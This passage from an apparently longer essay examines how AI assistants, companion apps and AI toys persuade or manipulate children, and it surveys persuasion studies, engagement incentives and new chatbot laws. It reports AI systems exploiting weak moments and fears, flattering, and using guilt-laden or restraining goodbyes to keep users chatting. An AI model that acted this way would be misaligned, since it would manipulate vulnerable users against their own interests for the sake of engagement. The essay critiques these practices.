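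An AI system's praise can also depend on what it knows about the child. According to WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism*, Stanford researchers gave four language models 600 essays by middle-school students, then submitted the same essays again with details such as the writer's gender, race or level of motivation. The models praised an essay more, and criticised it less usefully, when they were told that a girl wrote it.

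## What a detailed model of the child adds

In the Stanford test, a few details about the writer were enough to change a language model's comments on an essay. A model of a child built up over months contains far more detail, and it can matter even when it doesn't change the assistant's wording, as in the timed prompt.

### Four uses of the same knowledge

An assistant can use what it knows about the girl in at least four ways when it tries to get her to practise.

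| Use of the child model | What the assistant knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing content she can understand | She reads rhythms slowly but claps them well | It explains the hard bar as a clapping pattern |
| Choosing a reason she already holds | She wants to play at the concert | It sends the reminder |
| Choosing the moment of least resistance | She usually gives in on Sunday evenings | It sends the timed prompt |
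| Choosing the fear that works | She dreads falling behind Lena | It sends the comparison |

If the girl were rested, calm and aware of why she was getting the message, the clapping pattern would help her at least as much as before, and the concert would still be a reason to practise. The timed prompt would lose its advantage, which depended on her being too low to refuse. The comparison with Lena would lose most of its force, since a calm child can see that Lena's practice has no bearing on the hard bar. Suitable content and her own reasons inform her judgement, while exploiting a weak moment or a fear depends on her judging badly.

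Knowledge of a child can turn the same words from motivation into manipulation. Of the assistant's 40 practice requests, 14 (35%) led the child to pick up the violin, but on Sunday evenings the figure was 80%. Requests sent at random times will sometimes reach her on a bad evening by accident, whereas an assistant that has learned to ask on Sunday evenings raises its success rate by 45 percentage points without improving the request.

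### A good teacher also picks the moment

Good teachers also choose when to raise things with a pupil. A violin teacher may wait to bring up a wrong note until the pupil has played something well because, like the mother who waits until her daughter is fed and calm, she wants him to be able to think about it. If she asked him for extra rehearsals in front of his parents because he couldn't refuse there, she would be doing what the timed prompt does, and being a teacher wouldn't excuse it.

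Software could also look for good moments, depending on what it counts. Suppose that ten of the requests came on Saturday mornings and ten on Sundays. On Saturdays the girl agreed to only four but played for 25 minutes each time, for a total of 100 minutes. On Sundays she agreed to eight but played for five minutes each time, for a total of 40. The software would choose Sundays if it counted agreements and Saturdays if it counted minutes. But counting minutes is not a complete solution, since a frightened child may also practise for a long time.

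Appeals to fear are harder to rule out, because some fears are good reasons to practice. If the girl is afraid of getting the hard bar wrong in front of an audience, the assistant can fairly mention that risk, which practice would reduce. But if the assistant tries out her fears one after another and keeps the one that produces the most practice, it is choosing a fear for its strength, whether or not that fear has anything to do with the music. Even if chosen this way, a warning about a mistake on stage would still be true and relevant, so she could at least weigh it, but she could do little with her dread of Lena except feel it.

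Suitable content and familiar reasons can also mislead. The girl wants to play at the concert, but she also wants to visit her grandmother on Saturday, and she is tired. An assistant that knows all this and mentions only the concert tells her nothing false, but it gives her a lopsided picture of her own reasons. A violin teacher may be just as one-sided, but the girl knows that a violin teacher will favour the violin. Simple wording can hide things too, as when an explanation of a subscription leaves out the price because prices are complicated. Both uses can respect a child's judgement, but only if the reason bears on the decision and the assistant doesn't hide the reasons against.

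Parents often know their children better than any assistant does, but children also know their parents. The violinist can learn that her teacher is grumpy before lunch and plan around it, but she has no such knowledge of the company behind her assistant. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) calls this a deepening asymmetry of power. Kopp describes commercial systems that record which tactics, such as scarcity, social proof and emotional appeal, have worked on a user and choose between them accordingly. Some systems also infer a person's state during a conversation, act on it and then discard it, so limiting what an assistant may remember would not always prevent it from using a weak moment.

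### The leaked Facebook document

Companies were interested in teenagers' weak moments before chatbots became common. Facebook confirmed that the 23-page document from 2017 that Susser and colleagues discuss was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). According to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017), two Facebook executives in Australia wrote the document, which explained how posts, comments and interactions could reveal when people felt "defeated", "overwhelmed" or "a failure". It was reportedly part of a pitch to a major Australian bank. According to SFist (2017), it covered times when teenagers felt good and confident as well as "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

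Facebook rejected the accusation (Silicon Republic, *Facebook denies it manipulates vulnerable teens for advertising*, 2017). It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. According to the company, an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, using anonymous, aggregated data, and nobody had ever used it to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

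If that reply is accurate, no teenager saw an ad because she felt worthless, and the document shows only that some employees expected such information to interest an advertiser. The point about aggregated data is less reassuring than it sounds, because data without names can still show when teenagers as a group tend to feel worst, and an advertiser could buy ads at those hours without knowing who is sad. An AI assistant could be more precise, because it has a record of one child's evenings and also writes the messages that child receives.

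### Does personal information make a language model more persuasive?

The argument so far assumes that knowledge about a person makes messages work better. Experiments with adults disagree about how much it does.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation). Compared with people who debated a human without these facts, those who debated GPT-4 with them had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Human debaters gained no detectable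 advantage from the same facts.

That comparison combines the effect of the model with the effect of the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their contribution. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*, and the difference is no longer significant (P = 0.07). The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so they may have helped a great deal or not at all.

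A much larger project found that personal information added little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Some models received the person's current opinion and the reasons for it. The researchers trained others on such data plus nine details, including age and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence helped more, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

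Other studies fall between these two. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological traits, such as personality or moral values, could shift attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of charity appeals. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, and messages tailored to the wrong group consistently did worst. A mistaken model of the child could backfire in the same way. If the girl doesn't care how much Lena practises, the comparison may work less well than a plain reminder.

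*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the timed prompt, and also the smallest. In it, 24 adults wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to infer their state and adapt to it without saying so. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%). While the sensing was secret, they also rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals.

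The bodily signals may not fully explain this result. Only the version of the chatbot that received the signals was also instructed to adapt, and it asked fewer questions, so a more assertive style might explain part of the effect. Halfway through the session, the experimenter told the participants about the sensing. They then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that it moved their opinions any less. Because the warning always came at the same point, tiredness or practice could also have affected the ratings.

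Only one of the experiments lasted several days. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 adults discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. People felt closer to the assistant with each session, but neither memory nor a profile added to that closeness. Those whose assistant had memory did come to reveal personal details slightly faster. The girl's assistant might likewise learn more about her because it remembers what she has already told it.

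### Why the results differ, and what they leave out

The results probably differ partly because the studies counted different things as personal information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points to earlier work in which demographic facts did little, and suggests that personality traits or moral values are what make personalisation effective. That fits the positive results with trait-matched messages but doesn't fully explain the British experiments, where some models had people's own reasons for their opinions and still gained very little from them.

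The subject may matter too. Adults have usually heard the familiar arguments about a political issue, so a new fact may persuade them more than a better-chosen argument. Salvi and colleagues also had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, so their interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit.

None of these experiments tested the knowledge that matters most for the violinist, which is a long record of which messages have worked on a particular person and when. Their models had information about who people were, what they thought or how fast their hearts were beating. A political chat that averages nine minutes is too short to produce such a record, but an assistant that sends 40 requests in an autumn can build one. Akbulut and colleagues, in the earlier Google DeepMind paper on harmful manipulation, also note that studies of AI persuasion have measured changes in belief and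 not in behaviour. An assistant that gets a girl to pick up a violin changes her behaviour, and it may not need to change her mind about anything.

All of the participants were also adults, so the small effect in the British experiments is weak reassurance about a child who talks to the same assistant for months. It would also be wrong to multiply that effect by 200 messages and conclude that the total effect is large. The influence could build up, or she could get used to the Sunday requests and start ignoring them.

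Long contact doesn't necessarily teach people how far to trust an assistant either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with repeated conversations. Unless participants learned the correct answers afterwards, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The violinist gets that kind of feedback about the hard bar, because she can hear whether it improves, but she may never find out whether Lena had really practised.

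### Children's trust in machines

Machines can influence children without having any information about them. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 43 English children aged 7 to 9 had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, and 21 of the children did it alone. The other 22 sat with three small humanoid robots, which answered first and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than those who worked alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Their accuracy did not fall when the robots were right, so the novelty of the robots alone probably doesn't explain the mistakes. Adults who did the task conformed to a group of three people but not to the robots.

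The study didn't include a group of children with human peers, so it can't show whether robots influence children as much as classmates do. An adult had also brought in the robots, and the children may have been deferring to that adult. The children faced three robots that agreed with each other, which is a different kind of pressure from that of one assistant on a phone.

A single robot can sway students when it gives arguments. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students, about 18 years old on average, discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot. The robot argued for the correct answer on six of them and for the wrong answer on two. It swayed 75% of the students, who did better than expected from their estimated ability when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Students agreed with the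 robot 94% of the time when it sounded certain and 71% when it sounded uncertain. Those who had used language models more were more likely to follow it.

Older children can be sceptical too. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* reports that older children trusted their partners less than younger children and adults did, and trusted them even less after mistakes. They stopped accepting help from partners that were unhelpful on purpose. However, they kept trusting a robot for longer if it apologised, while an apology from a human did not have this effect. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research poster, children preferred to ask people their health questions because they thought a chatbot, though fast and perhaps accurate, could not empathise.

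These findings are compatible if children's trust depends on whether they can tell the machine is wrong and how it presents itself. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children often overestimate what conversational agents know, especially when the agents do not disclose their limits. It also cites a study in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. A detailed model of a child could help, for instance by identifying subjects on which she tends to accept answers without checking them. It could also be used to make confident claims on those subjects.

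A detailed model of a child might also predict whether that child will respond to a show of affection. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two short chats to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. Both chats were about a student whose group had ignored her ideas. One chatbot wrote that it cared and was proud of her. The other gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among the children, 67% preferred the affectionate chatbot, compared with 53% of the parents. The children also trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64 on a five-point scale).

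The children who preferred the affectionate chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety, on average, than those who preferred the factual one. The children read the chats but didn't take part in them, and the study can't show that loneliness or anxiety caused the preference. Still, an assistant that had inferred that a girl was anxious and not getting on with her parents would have some reason to expect "I'm so proud of you" to work on her. Training that rewards a model for keeping users happy could lead it to act on that inference even if nobody at the company planned it.

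### The effect of being watched

Observation can affect a child even if the assistant never uses what it collects. In 1975 Lepper and Greene, who had worked on the felt-tip pen experiment, gave preschoolers puzzles and told some that a television camera would monitor them. Weeks later, when the puzzles were available in the classroom and nobody seemed to be watching, those children showed less interest in them than children who had played unobserved. Promising a reward also reduced interest, but the camera had a separate effect.

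The watcher's purpose seems to matter. In 1993 Enzle and Anderson found that surveillance lowered adults' interest in a task when the watcher wanted to check up on or evaluate them, but not when the watcher was only curious. By that finding, a recording the violinist makes to hear her own mistakes should do less damage than one her mother uses to check whether she practised.

Research on parents and teenagers shows why closer monitoring doesn't always tell parents more about their children. In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr questioned 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and found that parents knew things mainly because their children had told them. What the children volunteered was also more closely linked to staying out of trouble than their parents' questions and rules were. Many psychologists had taken findings like Barber's, that teenagers whose parents keep track of them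 get into less trouble, as a case for close monitoring. In 2013 Skyler Hawk and colleagues, who had followed Dutch adolescents over several years, reported that those who felt their parents had invaded their privacy became more secretive, and that their parents later knew less about them. Neither study was an experiment, and teenagers with something to hide may both confide less and notice more prying.

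Deciding what to tell whom is part of becoming independent. At 11, the violinist can tell her friend about a bad evening without telling her mother. An assistant that works out her Sunday moods from a table of times takes that choice away, because she never chose to tell it about them. A kind message such as "Sundays are hard for you, so let's skip today" might upset her, even though it asks nothing of her and uses what the assistant has worked out for her benefit.

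But she might not mind. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, adults found an assistant with memory no creepier than one without it. That assistant stored only what they had told it, though, and nobody has run a comparable trial with children and an assistant that infers what they have kept to themselves. Children may also feel less watched by software than by a parent, at least until they learn that a person can read what it has stored.

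A girl who knows that her assistant is always listening may enjoy the violin less and confide less. If nobody tells her, she avoids those effects but can't guard against what the assistant does with the information. It is better for designers to tell her and collect less. The assistant does need a microphone to praise her honestly for playing the hard bar, but she could switch it on for that bar only. The company would then have no recording of the rest of her evening. It should also delete the times at which she switched the microphone on, since those could also reveal something about her Sundays.

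## When continued use becomes the goal

Suppose the company does delete those times. It still has to decide how to measure a good week, and it could use either how well the girl plays or how much she uses the app. The two usually rise together. But if she has finished practising at nine in the evening and wants to go to bed, staying on the app adds to her use, which benefits the company, without improving her playing.

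A *conflict of interest* exists when someone who is supposed to act for another person also has an interest that could favor a different choice. A violin teacher who charges by the lesson has one when a family asks her whether their daughter should continue, though many teachers give honest advice anyway. Having a conflict of interest is different from manipulating someone, because a company that has one can still send only honest reminders, and a father can manipulate his daughter even when he has nothing to gain.

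The conflict can make a harmless method objectionable, as when a company keeps the stickers only because they bring children back to its app. Such a company has an *engagement objective*, a training or business goal measured by use of the product, such as minutes, messages or return visits. An assistant with the same goal could ask "One more try?" because longer sessions predict that families will renew their subscriptions, rather than because the child has nearly got the hard bar right.

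### Rules for persuasive technology

In the 1990s the Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg began studying computers designed to change what people think or do, a field he called *captology*, from "computers as persuasive technologies". In a 1998 paper he pointed out that the intent to persuade can come from the people who make a product, someone who gives it to the user, or the user. In the violinist's case it comes from all three, since the company built the assistant, her mother installed it and the girl wants to play at the concert, and problems start when they want different things.

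Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, offers a method for judging such products. According to UX Magazine's *Towards an Ethics of Persuasion*, it starts by listing everyone the product involves, then what each of them stands to gain and lose. If the girl stays ten minutes after she wanted to leave, the company gains a longer session and she loses some sleep. The list shows the conflict of interest, but not how much weight each loss deserves.

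Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), two researchers from Fogg's laboratory, proposed eight firmer principles in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*. Designers should not pursue an outcome, or act from a motive, that would be wrong in ordinary persuasion. They must take responsibility for every result they could reasonably have predicted, respect users' privacy as much as their own, and closely examine any product that passes personal information to someone else. They must not misinform. They should disclose their motives, methods and aims, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an ethical goal. The eighth principle is a golden rule. The researchers treat each violation as a risk factor, so the more principles a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical.

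Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also separate a persuader's motive from the intent. Three people might all intend to get a stranger to eat more fruit, one because she cares about the stranger's health, another because he wants more income for his family's farm, and the last because he hopes the stranger will get a bad piece and fall ill. They consider the farmer's motive fairly neutral, so the judgment depends more on his methods and the results. Most companies that sell assistants for children are in the farmer's position. They may sincerely want the girl to practise, but they also want the income.

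### What the golden rule misses when the user is a child

The golden rule forbids designers to persuade people to do anything the designers would not consent to be persuaded to do themselves. Its inventors support it with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone writing the rules of persuasion without knowing whether they would be the persuader or the person persuaded would want persuasion to benefit both.

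The rule forbids too much when applied to children. There is nothing wrong with an app persuading a 6-year-old to go to bed at eight o'clock, even if its 35-year-old designer would not let an app persuade him to do the same. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander discuss a similar case, in which a father who smokes a pack a day designs a technology to make his teenage son quit, though he wouldn't accept such persuasion himself. They conclude that the conflict with the rule calls for closer scrutiny but doesn't necessarily make the father's design unethical.

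The rule also allows too much. As worded, it covers what designers persuade people to do but not how. A designer who would gladly let someone talk him into practising the violin could send the comparison with Lena without breaking the rule. Extending the rule to methods doesn't help much, because he would judge them by his own reactions. He knows the assistant isn't lonely, so he could honestly say he wouldn't mind getting the sad goodbye.

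A better version would ask what he would accept if he knew only what an 11-year-old knows, or what he would accept from another company's product in his own daughter's bedroom. Even then, he has a financial interest in the answer if his bonus depends on daily use. Designers can't remove a conflict of interest by questioning themselves, so somebody outside the company has to review the product too.

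### Goodbyes in companion apps

The clearest evidence of what products do when longer use is profitable comes from the moment a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. In the longest conversations, the share passed half. An app therefore often gets a clear sign that someone is about to leave, especially from its heaviest users.

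The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four messages with the app and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes per app, and two of them judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

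That contrast suggests that incentives matter, but Flourish differed from the other apps in more than its income. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy goodbye there may reflect what some user thought a dramatic character would say. The audit couldn't show whether anyone at the companies planned the replies or the replies arose in training. It does show that an app can produce them without a model of the user, since each conversation was new and only a few messages long.

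De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with an artificial companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults only read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results with those of the audit.

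| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
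| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The study's best-known figure is that manipulative goodbyes raised engagement by up to 14 times. This figure is for messages sent after a hint that there was something left to say. The hint increased messages by 3.37, a little over 14 times the 0.23 that people sent after a neutral goodbye. Time in the chat rose less steeply, from 16 seconds to 98. These are large effects for one sentence, but they amount to a minute or two of chat, and the experiment didn't test whether people came back the next day.

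People stayed for different reasons. Those who got the hint were curious, and all who replied showed it. Anger explained some of the extra messages under all five tactics but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people typing a quick complaint and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment had no detectable effect. Participants rated these feelings after the chat, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the message counts.

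The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was replying politely. One person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." A company that counted messages would record these people as engaged, though most were trying to leave.

In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, a hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were not detectably more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others or hold the company liable. Restraint and emotional neglect made readers more inclined to do all three. The risk of losing customers may therefore lead companies to drop the crudest goodbyes, but it won't lead them to drop the hint, which works best.

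### The sad goodbye

Of the five tactics, "I'll be lonely if you stop now" most resembles emotional neglect, which kept adults in the chat for the shortest time. That result doesn't show that the tactic is harmless to children, because all the experiments used adults, who had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes and probably didn't think she would suffer. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on a closer relationship. A 6-year-old who has talked to the same toy since her birthday, and who believes it has feelings, has much more reason to feel guilty.

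The sad goodbye would be objectionable even if the loneliness were real. Suppose a human violin teacher is lonely and tells an 11-year-old girl so at the end of each lesson. The teacher isn't lying, but the girl came to learn the violin and shouldn't have to look after her teacher's feelings. It is different when her grandmother says at the end of a visit that she will miss her, because their affection is the point of the visit and the girl can learn from it to consider other people.

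The message also comes after she has decided to stop, and it gives her no reason related to music to continue. An assistant could instead write, "You planned 20 minutes and you've done 15. Stop here or finish?" That might also persuade her to continue, but it reminds her of her own plan and leaves the choice to her. Asking again after she chose to stop would pressure her.

The sad goodbye would be wrong even without a conflict of interest. A school with nothing to sell could use it to get a child to practice scales for five more minutes, and it would still be a form of psychological control. A conflict of interest makes such messages more likely and gives outsiders a reason to look for them.

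### Apps and toys for children

Children's apps pressured children to keep playing before chatbots were common. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) examined the 133 apps that 160 American children aged 3 to 5 used most on their own devices. They counted a feature as manipulative if it was poorly suited to the child's age or reduced the child's autonomy, and if its purpose was to prolong play, sell something or get the child to watch advertisements. Unlike most of the philosophers' definitions, this one depends on whose goal the feature serves.

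Two adults played each app for 10 to 15 minutes. They found that 65% of the apps had features that prolonged play, and only 20% had no manipulative features of any kind. In a quarter of the apps, characters pressed the child to go on or disapproved if the child stopped. The cat in *My Talking Tom 2* asked, "Do you want to give up?" when the player chose not to start the next level. *Blockcraft 3D* sent absent players a notification that "people are protesting your absence!" Other apps gave daily rewards or offered no visible way to stop between levels.

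Free apps had a median of three manipulative features, compared with one in paid apps. Children whose parents hadn't finished college used apps with somewhat more manipulative features. Radesky and colleagues picked the apps that held children's attention longest, so the figures probably overstate how common these features are in children's apps generally. The researchers didn't measure whether the features kept children playing.

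Unlike a scripted cat that repeats the same lines to every child, a toy with a language model can respond to whatever the child says about leaving. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of three such toys in which adult researchers said in several ways that they had to go. Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10, once answered, "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." When a researcher asked how it would feel if she left, it replied that it would be very sad. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, once said "Bummer" and suggested doing something fun instead. Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, said goodbye and added that it would be there whenever the researcher wanted to talk.

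The same toys also gave friendly, neutral goodbyes, and Murray and colleagues present their examples as a sample, without counting how often each kind of answer came up. In one of the oddest responses, Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video when a researcher said, "I want to play with my friends." This may have been a mistake, perhaps because the software treated "play" as a command, but a child on her way out could still stop to watch the video.

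The same group tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises the results, which cover unsafe content and privacy but not how the toys respond to goodbyes. Two toys gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A toy that persuades a child to keep talking may therefore also expose her to weaker safeguards. Kumma did better than the year before and cut off even long inappropriate conversations. OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day after the 2025 report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Outside testing can evidently change a product when a supplier acts on the results.

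Adults who look for clingy behaviour in AI toys may find more of it than children would notice. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that eight children given AI toys by University of Washington researchers were curious at first, but then became frustrated and came to dislike the toys. Eight children at one event can't show what happens over months at home, but their reaction is a reminder that a toy can fail to hold a child's attention.

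### Two kinds of streak

A *streak* counts the days in a row that someone has done something, and resets to zero after a missed day. Suppose the violinist has a 30-day streak. On Saturday she visits her grandmother, leaves her tablet at home and practices for half an hour. On Sunday she is tired, so she opens the app for ten seconds and doesn't practice. A streak that protects her practice habit would count Saturday, as long as she could enter it later, but not Sunday, while a streak that protects app use would count only Sunday.

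Miko 3 gives a child a "Daily Bonus" of gems for each day she plays with it, whatever she does or learns. The gems unlock stickers, and Miko 3 also shows her the ones she hasn't earned yet.

Even a practice streak can distort what a child cares about. In seven studies published in 2023, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that consumers treated keeping a recorded streak as a goal in itself. They were less likely to continue an activity when the record showed a broken streak rather than an intact one, even if they had done the same amount. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues followed 96 adults who were trying to form a daily habit and found that missing one day made little difference. A counter that drops from 30 to 0 after one missed day therefore exaggerates what the girl has lost.

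A better counter would show that she played on 29 of the last 30 days. It would allow for illness and rest, and it would disappear once she practised without it. These changes would help her keep the habit, but they would also make it easier for her to stay away from the app, so a company that aims to increase engagement has a reason to leave them out. If the company also sells a way to repair a broken streak, it earns money from her fear of losing one.

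### If a product has to be used to help

A company could fairly object that an assistant can't help a child who never opens it. The reminder increases use, and so does a better explanation of the hard bar. If bringing a child back were suspicious in itself, assistants that children return to because they are useful would be suspect too.

Continued use becomes the goal when a company wants it whether or not it serves the child's goal. This affects the company's decisions when less use would help the child just as much. Suppose it tests two versions of the assistant with 1,000 children each. Both groups learn a piece equally well in three weeks, but one spends 25 minutes a day in the app and the other spends ten. A company that wants use only as far as it helps the child will release the ten-minute version and count the saved time as a benefit. If use is the goal, the company will release the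 25-minute version, and it can still truthfully advertise that children learn the piece.

The end of a goal is another such case. After the concert, the assistant can ask once whether the girl wants to work towards something else. If she says no, the practice prompts should stop, even though she may never open the app again.

Every company has some reason to encourage use, because families rarely renew a subscription to a product they don't use. But some ways of charging create a bigger conflict of interest than others. Common Sense Media found AI toys that present themselves as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month, about an hour a day. A company that charges this way earns more from a child who is too attached to stop after an hour. If a school paid a fixed yearly fee instead, the company would still depend on renewal, but it would earn nothing from an extra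 hour of use. In a poll by Common Sense Media, 70% of parents considered it very or extremely important that an AI toy help their child learn, while 56% said they didn't want it to be a companion.

The distinction is less clear for products that are only meant to be fun. A child who talks to a toy dragon for half an hour because she likes it doesn't need a further goal, just as she doesn't need one to play on a swing, and the time she spends is some indication of how much she enjoys it. But any time after she says goodbye may not reflect enjoyment. In the experiment that varied the length of the chat, adults who got the hint stayed longer than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect continuing to be any more fun. A toy company that wanted to measure enjoyment could count only the minutes before the first goodbye.

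## How laws draw the line

Companies whose chatbots keep children talking after they say goodbye are unlikely to stop voluntarily, and several American states no longer rely on them to. In 2025, legislators mostly required chatbots to disclose that they were AI and to respond properly to suicidal users, according to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI rules. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and some of those that passed regulate how a chatbot may influence a child.

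The laws differ mainly in what someone would have to prove. In New York, it is usually enough that the chatbot produced something on a list of prohibited outputs. In Washington and Oregon, the company's purpose often matters too. The European Union requires both distorted behaviour and serious harm. California combines a list of prohibitions with default settings that only a parent can change.

| Law | What it targets | Applies from |
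|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Distorted behaviour that causes significant harm, or is likely to | 2 February 2025 |
| New York S9051B | Twelve "unsafe" features | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | A few practices, some only if they serve a certain purpose | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Fourteen behaviours, plus memory and notifications that no parent has allowed | 1 July 2027 |

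### New York's list

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans "unsafe AI companion features" for anyone under 18. It covers any generative AI that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The violinist's assistant would qualify even if nobody designed it as a friend. The law exempts customer service, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else, and a business's internal systems, but it has no exemption for education.

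Four of the twelve features concern dangerous content or conduct, such as promoting self-harm, producing sexual material, encouraging secrecy, or letting engagement override safety guardrails. The other eight concern the relationship between the chatbot and the child. An operator may not provide a chatbot that does any of the following with a minor:

- suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions
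- implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- presents outputs as its own opinions or as emotional appeals
- engages in "flattery or sycophancy"
- brings up the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
- uses health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
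- has any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general has named it in a regulation.

"I'll be lonely if you stop now" fails the first of these tests, whether or not it keeps the girl in the chat, and so does "I'm so proud of you." The law doesn't define flattery, but "You're incredible" probably counts if she has just played badly. It is less clearly flattery if she has just played the hard bar perfectly for the first time.

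Some of the rules also affect ordinary teaching. An app that calls itself "your violin teacher" implies a professional relationship. "I think you rushed the third beat" is phrased as an opinion, but a company can have the app say "You rushed the third beat" instead without disadvantaging the child. Research also better supports comments that describe the playing.

The rule on emotions could be worse for her, because one of the better-supported ways to motivate a child is to acknowledge her feelings. If the assistant tells the girl, "I know you're bored with this bar," when she hasn't mentioned being bored, that may count as unsolicited content about her emotions, so a cautious company will leave the sentence out.

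The list applies to features that produce such outputs "at any point" during an interaction. If an assistant sent 20 replies a day to each of 50,000 children in New York, and flattered the child in one reply out of 100,000, it would send ten flattering replies a day. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the company could owe up to $250,000 for one day if each flattering reply counted as a separate violation.

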